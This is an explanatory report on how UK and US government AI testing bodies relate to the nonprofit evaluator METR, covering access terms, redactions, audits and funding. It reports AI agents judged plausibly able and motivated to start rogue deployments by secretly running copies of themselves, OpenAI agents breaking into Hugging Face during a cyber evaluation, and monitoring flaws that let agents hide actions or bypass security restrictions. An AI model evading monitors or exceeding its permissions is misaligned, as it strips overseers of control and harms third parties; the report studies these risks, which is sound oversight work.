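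Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A small unit inside a standards agency can produce an excellent report that nobody in power reads. Staff who work beside the president's advisers might be able to warn them before a model comes out, and a White House that relies on the centre has a reason to ask Congress for a larger budget for it. An official gave The Information a more practical reason, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

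So far the critics have the better evidence about openness, because the reports stopped on officials' instructions and have not resumed. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a finding, although secrecy would make that hard to discover. The optimists' prediction is easier to test, but the new arrangement was only weeks old in November, when the centre still had the same $10 million a year and no permanent director.

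Congress could better protect the centre by writing it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST. Draft bills to do this existed by May 2026, but none had passed. The Congressional Research Service mentions two broader proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require tests of certain models before deployment, while a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing. A permanent centre would be harder to abolish or neglect, but it would still need a specific power to obtain models and a specific duty to publish.

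### Powers that only a state has

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a state has information and legal powers that a nonprofit cannot acquire.

| What a state could do | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Use classified threat information | The institute works with security agencies, but does not disclose how far its tests use secret material | Yes: the centre's agreements allow classified testing, and Order 14409 requires a classified benchmark |
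| Make a developer hand over a model or disclose test results | No known use of such a power by the institute | Not under the centre's agreements or Order 14409, which are voluntary |
| Make a developer suspend a model | No known case | Yes, with an Anthropic model in 2026 |

The UK institute has run exercises and briefings with national security partners to prepare the government for future AI abilities. Those partners can tell the institute which attacks they see in practice, and its testers can use this information without typing anything secret into a company's model. METR could get some of it by working with a government, but only if officials chose to share it.

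Neither government uses its testing programme to compel disclosure. In the US, Order 14409 says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, approval or permits for new models. Agencies therefore can't use that section to create a licensing system, but the order doesn't prevent Congress from passing one, and it preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition described in National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

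The Commerce Department used such powers that same month, June, to impose export controls on Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, which was probably part of the same episode. Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly took part in talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

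METR could have warned Anthropic or the public about a model, but it could not have ordered the company to withdraw it. A government that can do so has far more influence over a developer, even one that takes part in tests voluntarily. That influence can be abused. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that letting officials help choose a model's first users could let them use that choice against companies in conflict with the administration. A government can also have the power to suspend a model without knowing what the model can do. To find out, the US centre still depends on the developer's consent, or on what its evaluators can learn after the model is on sale.

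## What the nonprofits still do now that the institutes exist

METR still tests new models. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. But much of its work that year was about how AI companies use models internally, which the government testing agreements barely cover. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models before release did not adequately manage their risks, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. A company might have an unreleased model write its software for months, and a government test shortly before launch would come too late to prevent harm during that time.

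### The first Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It was studying the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without people at the company knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and calls the exercise a pilot.

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models in their own work. METR then studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and the systems the companies used to monitor them. All three matter, because an agent that could start a rogue deployment might not tend to do so, and a good monitor might at once catch one that tried.

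METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. An agent could have a motive without anything like human resentment. For example, secretly running extra copies of itself might let it finish a task sooner. The conclusion does not mean that any agent actually started a rogue deployment.

METR called its own assessment the most rigorous independent one of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, though few other outsiders have seen the internal models of four rival companies. The assessment covered only companies that agreed to take part. xAI, which has given METR access for other work, was not among the four.

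METR also tested some of these defences directly. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 26 August, METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

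Hugging Face's records might show how an attacker got in, but an outsider would need OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI had run them. METR lists the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI, whereas an official accident investigator would normally have a legal right to the evidence.

METR had prepared for this kind of work in July, when it published a list of questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer. It also described the access this might require and how investigators should share their findings. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. The US government's own testing centre had stopped publishing by then.

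### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. They had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that workload equals roughly half a year of one person's time.

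They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

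The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that this figure might be lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster by comparison, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

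METR's access to unreleased models also raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its safety report on a public model, Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models it had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who looked only at public models would have missed them.

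The index may also exaggerate improvement in work where success is harder to define, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent rate look more dramatic. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered that figure very uncertain. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old rate, and the causes simply add up, the 80% estimate implies that the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

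Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the latest internal model reported working about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a team might spend half of a 100-day project waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the other 50 days of work 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast as before.

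METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about these limits several times during the study. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the finding.

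### Checking the companies' own conclusions

METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR published a review of the February report, which had concluded that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with a list of the differences.

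In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but put the speed-up at less than double. METR could read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that the company might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement could still be accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

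METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who has moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, went further after reading her colleagues' November study. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy.

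These disagreements matter because a company that crosses a threshold may have to add expensive new protections, which gives it a reason to decide that it has not crossed one. METR can now check from the inside whether one company is following the kind of policy that ARC Evals helped to devise.

### Six researchers with company laptops

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the terms on which six METR researchers would work inside the company. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators.

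| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove some information and the evaluator can publicly challenge this | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove only information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal as long as it does not reveal the removed information. This is a large change from the pilots of 2022 and 2023, when ARC Evals needed a company's consent to publish anything.

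The accounts of what Anthropic can protect differ slightly. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic may ask METR to remove the same subjects from its publications. The difference matters for architecture, the design of the model itself, because METR researchers can take the design into account even if they can't write about it, but may miss a danger if they never see it.

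SecureBio has a much weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one, and Anthropic must approve the new review before it is published. Anthropic has reason to be careful, because a detailed discussion could help someone make a weapon, but its right of approval would also let it hold back a review that was merely embarrassing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review was finished.

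Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom banking regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs finds the comparison unflattering, because large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive and hopes other developers will follow Anthropic's example.

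Krell is right about the numbers, but a bank examiner also has a regulator's authority behind them. If Anthropic ignores what METR finds, METR's main recourse is to publish it.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI promised a similar arrangement after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay. In mid-October UA.News still described the arrangement as a promise. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood inside for the joint exercise they published that month, but that work ended on 11 August, before the promise. Its terms were also much stricter than the terms METR had at Anthropic.

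The evaluators could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and did not let its laptops leave the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed on their own.

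The exercise was still useful because it exposed a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. Another flaw might have let OpenAI's Codex programming agents get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told the two nonprofits that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but the nonprofits had not checked the fixes.

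METR and Redwood expected future exercises to be more transparent. OpenAI would have to change its terms considerably to match Anthropic's, especially by letting evaluators publish their conclusions in full and say when OpenAI had removed something.

### How independent is METR's work?

Money is probably the smallest threat to METR's independence. METR took no payment for the November study and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. An evaluator that depended on free tokens for its whole research programme would have more to lose, but Anthropic's control over information was a much greater problem in this study.

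The terms of the November study allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which was the only response its terms permitted, and acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than they should.

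Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

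His argument about rivals is reasonable, since describing a better training method could help another company use it. But a company could make the same argument about almost anything interesting in its research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It is hard to tell whether the conclusion would help the company commercially, because faster progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

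The removals are more damaging because the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. A reader might be fairly comfortable relying on METR's summary if the evidence were clear, but when experts who have seen the same data disagree, other researchers need to see it to decide who is right.

A government could help with this problem. The US centre can work with classified material, so it could presumably handle a company's trade secrets too. It could read the full study and say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, without revealing the details. METR does not report that any government did this in November.

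METR's record gives some reassurance that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. It disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May and the company's position on the early-warning threshold in November. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the entire review, under terms that predated the embedding agreement. Anthropic removed nothing, and the changes METR made after the company's comments were minor and altered no conclusions.

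But published reviews are weak evidence about company vetoes, because a blocked review never appears. The new terms at Anthropic are valuable mainly because they remove this doubt for METR's work. Anthropic can still choose its evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern in itself, according to CNA.

Anthropic can also stop outside testing. After its models were involved in security incidents during cyber evaluations, it halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It later resumed them with new requirements for the organisations running them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic had a good safety reason for the pause, but the episode shows how quickly an evaluator can lose access that depends only on the company's consent.

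Companies also have legitimate worries about outside evaluators. Evaluators might take what they learn to a rival, and attackers may see an evaluator as an easier target than the company. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it will need to spend more on security as it holds more companies' secrets.

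### Who would pay for outside audits?

METR's access at Anthropic began as one company's choice, but governments and companies are now discussing arrangements that could make outside review routine. UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported in September that the agreement also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

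New audit rules in California and Illinois, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, could create firmer demand for outside auditors, and companies required to hire one will probably expect to pay. How the rules affect the nonprofits will depend heavily on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can publish without the company's approval.

METR does not accept compensation for risk assessments, so under its present rules it could not take part in this market as an ordinary supplier, though commercial firms could. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on evaluating models and on adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. A firm like this can charge enough to hire many more people, but a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client.

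METR could instead keep doing the work for free. Placing six researchers at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people. In 2023, Apollo Research put the cost per technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000, so 36 would cost between $5.4 million and $9 million a year. METR's recent funding commitments of about $71 million could cover that for several years, even if Californian salaries are considerably higher. Finding 36 suitable people would be harder, since METR has said that hiring is the main limit on its research.

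Alternatively, a public body could collect the money from developers and choose the evaluator, which would give the evaluator less reason to please the company it was examining. METR already has some experience of working for a public body, since it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. A government could use such audit rules to fund work that donors now support, while keeping the evaluator outside both government and industry.

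An audit requirement might also achieve little. If a company could comply with a short review by a friendly firm, METR's more intrusive evaluations could become harder to obtain, because the company would already have met its legal duty. Requiring access to unreleased models and internal staff would make that less likely.

### Which tasks governments have taken over

The British and American governments have taken over different parts of the work. The UK institute now competes with METR in some areas and cooperates with it in others.

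Public reporting is the clearest difference between the two countries. The UK institute publishes trends and some results for individual models. The US centre has not reported publicly since June, so outsiders depend much more on work such as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented METR's tests of public models that November. Other researchers can run their own tests on those models, but they cannot examine the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report two weeks earlier.

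In the table, "replaced" means a government body now does most of the work itself. "Works with them" includes cases where the nonprofit and the government body do the work separately but their results complement each other.

| Task | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | Mostly replaced: the institute writes many of its own tests, though it still uses METR's time horizon | Partly replaced: the centre runs its own tests, while METR separately tests many of the same companies' models |
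| Classified threat testing | A government task that the nonprofits never had; the institute does not disclose how much it does | A government task that the nonprofits never had |
| Incident investigation | Works with them: the institute studies incidents in its own tests, and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack | Largely left to them: METR investigated the attack and gave evidence to the Senate |
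| Review inside companies | Works with them: the institute attacks companies' monitoring systems, while METR also examines how companies use AI internally | Largely left to them: METR works inside Anthropic, and METR and Redwood ran the pilot at OpenAI |
| Public reporting | Works with them: both the institute and METR publish results | Largely left to them since June 2026 |
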